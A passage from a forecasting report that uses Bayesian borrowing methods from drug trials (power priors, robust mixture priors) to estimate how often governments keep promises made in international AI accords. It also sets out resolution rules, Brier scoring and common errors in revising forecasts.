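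If the forecaster treats τ as unknown, the weight on the new record also depends on how well the two records agree. *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* (Röver and Friede, 2020) illustrates this with a trial of 25 patients and an earlier one of 400. Merging them would give the small trial a weight of 5.9%. With a modest prior on τ, the small trial gets 29% when the two results coincide, 38% when they differ moderately and 63% when they differ a lot. Its weight rises because disagreement is evidence of a large τ, which makes the earlier trial less informative.

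The same paper includes a real case from Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is so rare that a randomised trial recruited only 12 patients. An observational study had 88. Simply merging the two would have given the trial a weight of 13.5%, but the hierarchical model gave it 39.5%. Röver and Friede conclude that fears of a large old dataset swamping a small new one are "largely unwarranted", as long as the analyst allows for between-study variation.

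### The power prior

The power prior puts the "equal but discounted" approach into mathematical form by raising the probability of the old results to a power δ (delta) between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes with x successes in N old cases and a flat starting distribution, Gravestock and Held show that the prior becomes

Beta(1 + δx, 1 + δ(N − x)).

Each old case then counts as a fraction δ of a new one. Excluding AI pledges, the three latest summit reports contain 576 scores, 341 of them for full compliance. If δ is 1, the prior is Beta(342, 236), and five AI results get a weight of less than 1%. If δ is 1/72, the 576 scores count as eight cases. The flat starting distribution adds two more, so m = 10 and the five AI results get a weight of one third.

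A fraction such as 1/72 is hard to justify directly, but the forecaster can derive it from τ. For a single old class, Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, give the conversion

δ = 1 / (1 + 2τ²/s²),

where s is the standard error of the old rate. For the 576 scores, s is about 2 points. A τ of 15 points then gives a δ of about 1/108, so the scores count as 5.3 promises. The scores are correlated, but even if they were worth only 100 independent ones, s would be 4.9 points and δ about 1/20, and they would still count as 5.1 promises. The correction for shared signatories therefore hardly matters for a large old record once τ is in the calculation. It still matters for the small AI record.

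The discount can be large in medicine too. When Röver and Friede applied their method to a heart failure trial with 3,445 patients, its results gave as much information for planning a similar trial as data from 399 patients.

Gravestock and Held also estimate δ from the data, by taking the value that makes the new results most probable. This works badly with a short record. AI promises have a delivery rate of 60% in the middle count, close to the 59% for the old pledges, so the method would set δ to 1 and merge the records completely based on five results.

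### The robust mixture prior

The hierarchical model assumes that AI accords belong to the same family as the past classes. A robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that they do not. It combines the historical prior with a vague one, usually the flat Beta(1,1):

prior = (1 − v) × Beta(a, b) + v × Beta(1, 1).

Weber and colleagues interpret v as the probability that the old data are irrelevant to the new case. After the new results, each component follows the usual beta update, and v changes too. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the rule:

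new v = v × f_V / [v × f_V + (1 − v) × f_H].

Here f_V is the probability of the observed results under the vague component, and f_H is their probability under the historical one. If the results would have been surprising under the historical prior, v rises and the old record loses influence. For a flat component, f_V is 1/(n + 1). For the historical one,

f_H = C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b),

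where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y promises out of n, and B is the beta function, available in any spreadsheet as a combination of gamma functions. Some papers write the weight for the historical component and others for the vague one, so a "weight of 0.8" can mean opposite things.

If the vague prior's weight, v, is 0, the mixture reduces to the hierarchical model, as *From priors to performance* (2026) points out. If v is 1, only the vague prior remains. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) places all such methods on a continuum between using the old data fully and ignoring them. Its example gives the vague prior a weight of 20%, as does the example in *bayprior* (2026), a software paper. Gravestock and Held use 10%.

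A mixture can be worth fewer observations than the average of its components. Neuenschwander and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted components, each worth 25 observations but centred on different values, which together are worth 13.7. Similarly, a mixture of 80% Beta(6,4) and 20% flat is worth about 5.8 accords if we match its variance to that of a single beta distribution, compared with 8.4 if we average the components.

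### What carries over from drug trials

The arithmetic is the same whether the yes-or-no outcomes come from patients or commitments, and the analyst still has to compare definitions before comparing results. Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, proposes sorting old data before any statistical borrowing into data that are usable as they are, usable after a repair, or unusable. The analyst has to do this without looking at whether the old and new results agree, because data that measure the wrong thing can agree by accident.

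Pan tested the procedure on simulated trials. In one scenario, the old data contained misclassified outcomes that could not be corrected. Fully merging the old and new data produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 60.8% of the time. A robust mixture, which includes a vague component, raised that to 91.8% but still left the estimate 4.8 points too low.

The treaty record needs the same sorting. A forecaster can fix the published summit averages by replacing them with the share of scores that indicate full compliance. Kyoto's 95% is unusable for Question A because it depends on purchased credits. The 128 arms control agreements are also unusable until someone codes whether their signatories met each dated promise.

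Drug trials differ from AI accords in other ways too. Researchers normally define a trial's outcome before treating anyone, whereas a coder of AI accords chooses the rule for a "dated promise" after most of the results are known. Patients are also closer to independent than promises from the same few governments. Medical regulators can ask how often a method would approve a useless drug over many trials, while a forecaster has only one AI record and wants a good estimate of the probability that the next promise will be kept.

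The safer direction for an error in τ may also be different here. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, regard overestimating τ as the less harmful mistake because it shifts weight from old studies to the new one. That makes sense when the new study is a carefully designed trial. But the AI record consists of five promises that were easy to keep, and one of its two misses is inferred from the lack of an announcement, so giving it more weight is not obviously cautious.

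### Choosing τ from a handful of classes

The report's four most relevant delivery rates are 62% for G7 pledges, 54% for G20 pledges, 41% for G20 pledges that name a date, and 75% for Kyoto targets that countries met without buying credits. Their standard deviation is 14 points. Dropping the dated G20 pledges, which the overall G20 rate already includes, lowers it to 11 points. Keeping only the G7 and G20 averages lowers it to 6 points, which would make m about 66.

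A standard deviation estimated from four numbers is very uncertain. If the true rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for τ runs from 8 points to more than 49 points. Rates that average 60% cannot have a standard deviation above 49 points, so the historical classes rule out only a very small τ.

Estimating τ from so few classes and then treating it as known is risky. Röver and Friede warn that with few studies, standard non-Bayesian methods estimate τ as zero almost half the time, even when the true variation is moderate. An estimate of zero means fully merging the two records, which is the least cautious option.

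The Bayesian alternative is to give τ its own prior. Röver and colleagues recommend one that gives small values about equal probability and large values steadily less. The half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, has this shape. They advise against the inverse-gamma distribution, a traditional choice for variances, because it tends to put too much probability on very large variation.

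With few classes, the result will depend heavily on the scale of this prior. A half-normal with scale 1 on the log-odds has a median of 0.67, which is about 16 percentage points at a delivery rate of 60%. A scale of 0.5 has a median of 0.34, or about 8 points. Gravestock and Held use a scale of 1, and so does *bayprior* in an example with only three past trials. The package also reports the full distribution of τ after the analysis, so a reviewer can see how much variation went into the estimate.

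A central value of 15 points is reasonable for Question A because it is close to the spread of the four rates and to the median of a common prior. A forecaster without special software can repeat the calculation with 10 points (m = 23) and 25 points (m = 2.8).

### Question A, step by step

The starting rate is 60%. With a τ of 15 percentage points, m is 0.24/0.0225 − 1, or 9.7. Rounding m to 10 simplifies the arithmetic and gives the Beta(6,4) prior from the predictive check.

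The middle count is three promises delivered out of five. Under the hierarchical model, this gives a posterior of Beta(6+3, 4+2), or Beta(9,6). Its mean is still 60%, because the AI rate equals the starting rate, but the central 95% of the distribution narrows from 30–86% to 35–82%.

The mixture puts 80% of the weight on Beta(6,4) and 20% on a flat prior. The 20% is close to the 25% suggested earlier for promises to hold a meeting or publish a report. Before counting any AI results, the expected delivery rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%, or 58%.

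Three deliveries in five had a probability of 28.0% under Beta(6,4) and 16.7% under the flat prior. The new share of the flat component is

(0.2 × 0.167) / (0.2 × 0.167 + 0.8 × 0.280) = 13%.

The historical component now has a mean of 60%, and the flat one, now Beta(4,3), has a mean of 57%. Weighting them by 87% and 13% gives an estimate of 59.6%.

Because of shared signatories, the five results carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correction therefore multiplies both the successes and the failures by 0.7, giving 2.1 and 1.4. This discounts the AI record in the same way that the power prior discounts the historical one. The results are now 1.55 times as probable under the historical component as under the flat one, down from 1.68 before the correction. The flat component has a 14% share, and the estimate is 59.5%.

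The answer to Question A is therefore about 60% for a promise to hold a meeting or publish a document within about a year. The underlying rate could plausibly be from 30% to 85%. The AI record has barely changed the forecast; it has mainly reduced the doubt about using summit pledges, from 20% to 14%.

Other results would have changed more. The next table uses five independent results, to keep the numbers easy to check.

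| Promises delivered | Share of the flat component afterwards | Estimate from the mixture | Estimate from Beta(6,4) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 of 5 | 28% | 42% | 47% |
| 2 of 5 | 17% | 52% | 53% |
| **3 of 5 (actual)** | **13%** | **60%** | **60%** |
| 4 of 5 | 14% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 of 5 | 25% | 76% | 73% |

The mixture and the plain prior give nearly the same estimate for two to four deliveries. They differ most after five failures, when the mixture gives the old record little weight and its estimate falls to 25%, compared with 40% for the plain prior. The main reason to use a mixture is this protection against an unsuitable reference class.

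The same steps work for Question B if gamma distributions replace the beta distributions and accord-years or state-years replace promises.

### How the estimate depends on τ, clustering and the coding rule

The next table gives the hierarchical estimate under different assumptions. Under "Clustered", promises from the general AI summits have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, so the strict, middle and broad counts are equivalent to 2, 3.5 and 4.7 independent results. Under "One cluster", all the promises have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, which lowers those numbers to 1.5, 2.3 and 2.6. The fourth column shows the middle count if the American–Chinese exchange did take place.

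| τ | Dependence | Strict: 2 of 2 | Middle, exchange met: 4 of 5 | Middle: 3 of 5 | Broad: 3 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (m = 23) | Independent | 63% | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| | Clustered | 63% | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| | One cluster | 63% | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 15 points (m = 9.7) | Independent | 67% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| | Clustered | 67% | 65% | 60% | 53% |
| | One cluster | 65% | 64% | 60% | 55% |
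| 25 points (m = 2.8) | Independent | 77% | 73% | 60% | 43% |
| | Clustered | 77% | 71% | 60% | 46% |
| | One cluster | 74% | 69% | 60% | 49% |

The coding rule affects the estimate most. With a τ of 15 points and clustered results, going from the strict to the broad count lowers the estimate by 14 points. Changing τ or the degree of clustering doesn't change the estimate from the middle count, because that count's rate matches the starting rate, but a larger τ widens the gap between the strict and broad estimates. With a τ of 25 points, the gap is 31 points, and 14 of those depend only on whether three late summits count as misses.

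The starting rate affects the estimate at least as much as the coding rule does. Its plausible range from the summit data was 40% to 75%. With the middle count, a τ of 15 points and 3.5 independent results, the low end gives an estimate of 45% and the high end gives 70%. Better evidence on how often governments keep dated promises in other fields would therefore improve the forecast more than adjusting τ more finely.

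Adding a 20% flat component to the prior changes little in the central case, which assumes a Beta(6,4) prior and independent results. The estimate moves from 67% to 68% for the strict count and from 50% to 48% for the broad one.

### How sensitive mixture priors are to their settings

In drug trials, mixture priors can be more fragile than this example suggests. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, varied four settings: the weight on the old data, and the centre, spread and shape of the vague component. All four strongly affected how often a simulated trial declared a useless drug effective. The paper studies continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, which have no natural limits. For yes-or-no outcomes, the flat prior is a standard choice, so the forecaster has fewer settings to get wrong.

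An extremely vague component can backfire by giving the historical component more weight even when the records conflict. It spreads its probability so thinly that almost any actual result is more likely under the historical component. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. With one delivery in five promises, the flat component's share rises from 20% to 28%, as it should. If Beta(0.1, 0.1) replaces the flat prior, the component's share falls from 20% to 11%, because most of its probability lies close to 0% and 100%.

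Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show that the paradox disappears if the analyst increases the vague component's share along with its spread. They compared several combinations of share and spread in a simulated trial with 50 control patients. One combination put 50% on a vague component carrying as much information as one patient, and another put 89% on a component carrying about a sixtieth as much. Both produced false positives at most 17% of the time over the plausible range of conflict between old and new data. Under extreme conflict, the false positive rate rose to 99% with the first combination but was 6% with the second. A statement such as "20% on the vague component" therefore means little unless the forecaster also states how vague the component is.

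Ratta and colleagues also suggest a more intuitive way to set the share. The analyst asks an expert which result would leave them evenly divided on whether the old data are relevant, then calculates the share that gives a 50% posterior at that result. For Question A with a flat component, a forecaster who would be evenly divided after one delivery in five should start with a share of 39%. If it would take five straight failures to leave them evenly divided, the share should be 14%. The default of 20% suits someone closer to the second view.

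Another check is to find the tipping point, the initial share of the flat component at which the conclusion would change. Weru and colleagues mention this as an aid to choosing the weight. With the middle count and 3.5 independent results, raising that share from 10% to 50% lowers the estimate only from 60% to 59%. Even a completely flat prior gives 56%. The forecast therefore stays "more likely than not" whatever the share, although the broad count or a lower starting rate could reverse it.

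The mean of the vague component matters more for promises to restrict AI models or admit inspectors. For these the starting rate is near 40%, the suggested share of the vague component is 50%, and there are no AI results yet. A flat component has a mean of 50%, so adding it raises the forecast to 45%. Doubt about the old record would make the forecaster more optimistic about the hardest promises, which makes no sense when most of the known differences point towards lower delivery. Replacing the flat component with Beta(0.8, 1.2) avoids this. It also carries the weight of two accords, but its mean is 40%, so the forecast stays at 40% while the uncertainty around it grows.

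## Revising the estimate as new results arrive

The forecast for a promise to hold a meeting or publish a document is about 60%, with a total weight of about 13.5 accords (10 from the prior and 3.5 from the AI record). A forecaster can calculate in advance how much the next result should change the forecast.

### How far one result moves the forecast

If the current forecast is a mean of p with total weight M, one more independent success raises it by (1 − p)/(M + 1), and one more failure lowers it by p/(M + 1). For a given weight, a higher forecast therefore falls more after a failure and rises less after a success. With a mean of 60% and a weight of 13.5, a failure lowers the forecast by about 4 points and a success raises it by about 3. With a mean of 70% and a weight of 14, the changes are about 5 and 2 points.

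A result usually carries less weight if it comes from a group of accords that already has results, because results within a group are correlated. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.5.

| Next result | If missed | If delivered |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated accord | −4 points | +3 points |
| Fourth result from the general AI summits | −2 points | +1 point |
| Second result from the US–China dialogue | −1 point | +3 points |

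Three results from the general summits count as 1.5 independent ones and four count as 1.6, so the fourth adds almost no weight and matters mainly because it changes the group's average. The US–China dialogue has one result, a miss. A second miss would add little, but a success would move the forecast about as much as an independent success, because it would differ from the only earlier result.

Correcting an old result can matter more than adding a new one. If the two governments confirmed that their November exchange took place, a failure would become a success. Because it is the dialogue's only result, it counts in full, and the forecast would rise by about 7 points, to about 67%. (The earlier sensitivity table gives 65% because it discounts all five results equally.)

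For Question B, the corrected five-year exit rate is 0.8% per signatory. A first formal exit would raise it to 1.7% if the forecaster counts it as one full independent event, or to 0.9% with the tenfold discount for shared signatories. Another year without exits would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Tests ahead

| Test | Date | Outcome it informs | Independence from earlier results |
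|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami | Mid-December 2026 | None directly, but they could confirm the November exchange or announce a new accord | Low |
| Next round of the US–China dialogue | None announced | Lapse | Low |
| US–China incident channel | None announced | Delivery, if the governments set a date | Low |
| Council of Europe convention enters into force | 1 April 2027, if the last ratification needed arrives in December 2026 | None directly, but leaving would then require notice | Fairly high |
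| AI summit in Geneva | 2027 | Lapse, and delivery of any promise due by then | Low |
| Fourth REAIM summit | July to September 2027, if past intervals hold | Lapse | Moderate |
| Follow-up to the Paris Call | No deadlines | Exit and lapse | Moderate |

Most of these tests concern lapse, so the delivery record may hardly grow in 2027 unless governments make new promises with dates.

The American–Chinese tests are closely related because they all depend on the same two leaders. Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). American policy also links these tests to the summit refusals. After the September deal, Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). AsiaOne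 expects trade to be the main unfinished business in Miami, so a summit without AI news would be only weak evidence that the dialogue has lapsed.

Ratifications of the convention are more independent because they depend on each country's domestic procedures. They still say nothing about Question A.

If the Geneva summit, the fifth in its series, takes place in 2027, it will show that governments still maintain the series. Whether the United States, Britain and China sign its text is a separate question, since a refusal is neither an exit nor a missed promise. In *Building Momentum*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, pledges to track commitments from past and future summits. Its findings could help a coder, although it also takes part in the summits and advises their hosts.

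The absence of a fourth REAIM summit would be hard to score without a cut-off date. A workable rule is to record a lapse if no government has held or announced the summit by the end of 2027. The Paris Call needs a similar rule, such as checking on its first anniversary, 9 November 2027, whether any of the six governments has disowned it and whether anyone still maintains it.

### Writing the question before the result

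A forecaster should write down five things before the result is known: the event, the deadline, the acceptable sources, what happens if the sources disagree, and what happens if they are silent. For the next round of the US–China dialogue, the question could read as follows:

Will the United States and China hold a round of their AI dialogue between 6 December 2026 and 30 June 2027? The answer is yes if both governments confirm the round on official websites by 31 July 2027. A leaders' meeting or a technical-level conversation does not count on its own. If only one government confirms it, reports by two international news agencies are enough. Otherwise the answer is no.

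This question tests whether the dialogue is still active, not whether the governments keep their promises, since neither has promised a round by June. The rule should accept either name for the dialogue, because Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls it the "AI" dialogue.

Excluding technical-level conversations matters because officials often describe contacts loosely. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce. Without the exclusion, one coder might count those conversations as a round and another might not.

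The month allowed for confirmation guards against relying on early reports. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stated that the September summit in Washington had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel the same day. A coder who relied on the first commentary could have recorded that nothing was agreed.

Mantic, a site with prediction-market questions, follows similar principles in its question on a joint US–Chinese AI document. The question lists the official websites that count and accepts reports by at least two major news agencies if there is a dispute. In the accompanying forecast, vague language on safety is much more likely than the specific document the question requires.

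Some promises are too vague to score under any rule, and the forecaster should leave them out of the delivery count. For example, Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). For outcomes that matter but are hard to test precisely, such as effect, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group that agrees to make a subjective judgement. The forecaster should choose its members before the result is known.

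### Scoring the forecast against two rivals

The Brier score measures how good a probability forecast was. For one question it is

(forecast − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster averages it over all resolved questions, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the promise is kept and 0.36 if it is missed. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

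The combined estimate is worth the effort only if it predicts better than either simpler forecast, the historical rate alone or the AI record alone. All three are now about 60%, so scoring them would not yet show which is best. They will diverge with the next result. After one more independent miss, the historical rate would still be 60%, the combined estimate would be 56%, and the AI record alone would be 3 in 6, or 50%.

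It takes many questions to show which of two forecasts is better, even when they are far apart. Suppose the true delivery rate is 60%, and one forecast uses that rate while the other uses 38%, the broad count of the AI record. On average the first will score 0.24 and the second 0.29, where lower is better, so the first leads by 0.05 per question. But each result shifts the comparison by about 0.22 either way, so a few undelivered commitments could put the second forecast ahead.

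If one forecast is exactly right and the other is wrong by d, the average lead per question is d². For rates near one half, the standard deviation of the lead on a single question is about d. After n independent questions, the average lead is therefore about d√n standard errors above zero. For the better forecast to be ahead 95% of the time, d√n must be about 1.64, which gives

n ≈ 2.7 / d².

| Forecasts compared | Gap | Independent questions needed |
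|---|---|---|
| Historical rate (60%) and strict AI record (100%) | 40 points | About 17 |
| Historical rate (60%) and broad AI record (38%) | 22 points | About 55 |
| Historical rate (60%) and middle AI record after one more miss (50%) | 10 points | About 270 |
| Historical rate (60%) and combined estimate after one more miss (56%) | 4 points | About 1,700 |

Only five promises in the middle count have fallen due in almost four years. At that pace, 55 questions would take about 40 years to resolve, or longer after correcting for shared signatories. The Brier score can therefore identify a very bad forecast of AI promises, but it can't show whether a prior size of 10 was better than one of 20.

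Testing the method on older promises would be quicker. A forecaster could take the first five G20 pledges on health, combine them with the record on other subjects, and predict how governments performed on the next health pledges. Repeating this for trade, energy and other subjects would show whether partial pooling is more accurate than the two simpler forecasts. The University of Toronto's compliance reports contain thousands of scores, although they would first need sorting by subject and date.

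Questions with obvious answers should stay out of the average Brier score, because a few of them would make any forecaster look skilled. Eleven forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The condition was met and no treaty followed, so the 1% forecast in Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty* earned a Brier score of 0.0001.

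### Errors in revision

The TikTok example also shows how easily a coder can count one result twice. Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast because its condition never occurred, but a coder who saw two forecasts and no treaty might record two failures.

Double counting is most likely when a forecaster updates from a running total. Suppose that the next independent promise is missed. The forecaster should add one failure to the current estimate, which lowers it to 56% and raises its weight from 13.5 to 14.5. A forecaster who instead adds the whole updated record, three deliveries in six, gets nearly the same mean, 57%, but the weight rises to 19.5 because the five old results are now counted twice. Later results will then move the forecast too little. This error has occurred if the total weight grows by more than one for each newly resolved promise.

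News coverage can cause the same mistake. Bessent's remarks, Trump's interview with NBC and the Chinese government's account all describe one meeting in Shenzhen, so together they count as at most one result.

Coders may be tempted to loosen a rule when a government has refused to sign something or a promised event has not clearly happened. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the article doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Under the rules set for the earlier accords, a coder who wants the November promise to succeed still can't count this conversation as the promised exchange, or treat Xi's general words as written confirmation of the military agreement that Bessent described.

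A forecaster who finds a real flaw in a rule can revise it, but must then apply the new version to every old case, including those in the historical record. Revisions are suspect when they follow unwelcome results and all push the rate in the same direction. A dated log of the rule's wording makes this pattern visible. In March 2026, a market on Mantic put the chance of a US–China agreement restricting frontier AI before 2027 at 6%. Users can ask an AI system to clarify that market's criteria and update the text while the market is open. This can fix an ambiguity, but it can also change the question that earlier forecasters were answering.

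Vague wording has the same effect even if no one edits it. In October 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance at 25% in Metaculus' *Will the Trump administration attempt to withdraw from key international arms control* (2025). "Attempt" could mean a threat, an announcement or formal notice, and "key" leaves open which agreements count. Since states carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave international organisations, the interpretation of "attempt" could change the probability by a factor of several.

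Changing the reference class after a surprise does more damage than either of these. If the next promise is missed, a forecaster might decide that dated G20 pledges, with a rate of 41%, were the right comparison. Moving the prior from 60% to 41% would lower the current estimate to 46% before counting the new miss, which justifies a drop of only 4 points. A much larger drop after one result means the forecaster has changed something else. The mixture prior already allows for doubt about the reference class and adjusts that doubt by a calculated amount. If a different class still seems better, the forecaster should keep scoring the old forecast alongside the new one.

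New signatures can also make a forecaster too optimistic about delivery. The Council of Europe convention had ten signatories on its opening day, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists 11 more since then, including Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania in 2026. In that time, only the EU ratified it. The new signatures add memberships to the exit count for Question B but are not evidence that anyone has kept a promise.

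Forecasters on Metaculus have treated signing a treaty and being party to it as quite different events. In January 2025, those answering Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty before 2030. In July 2025, those answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance that both countries would be party to one in 2030. For 2040, the figures were 71% for signing and 40% for being party. Six months of news and different groups of forecasters may explain part of the gap, but a signature without ratification would satisfy only the first question. If a delivery forecast rises in a month when no promise fell due and no old result was corrected, the forecaster has probably mistaken a signature for evidence of delivery.
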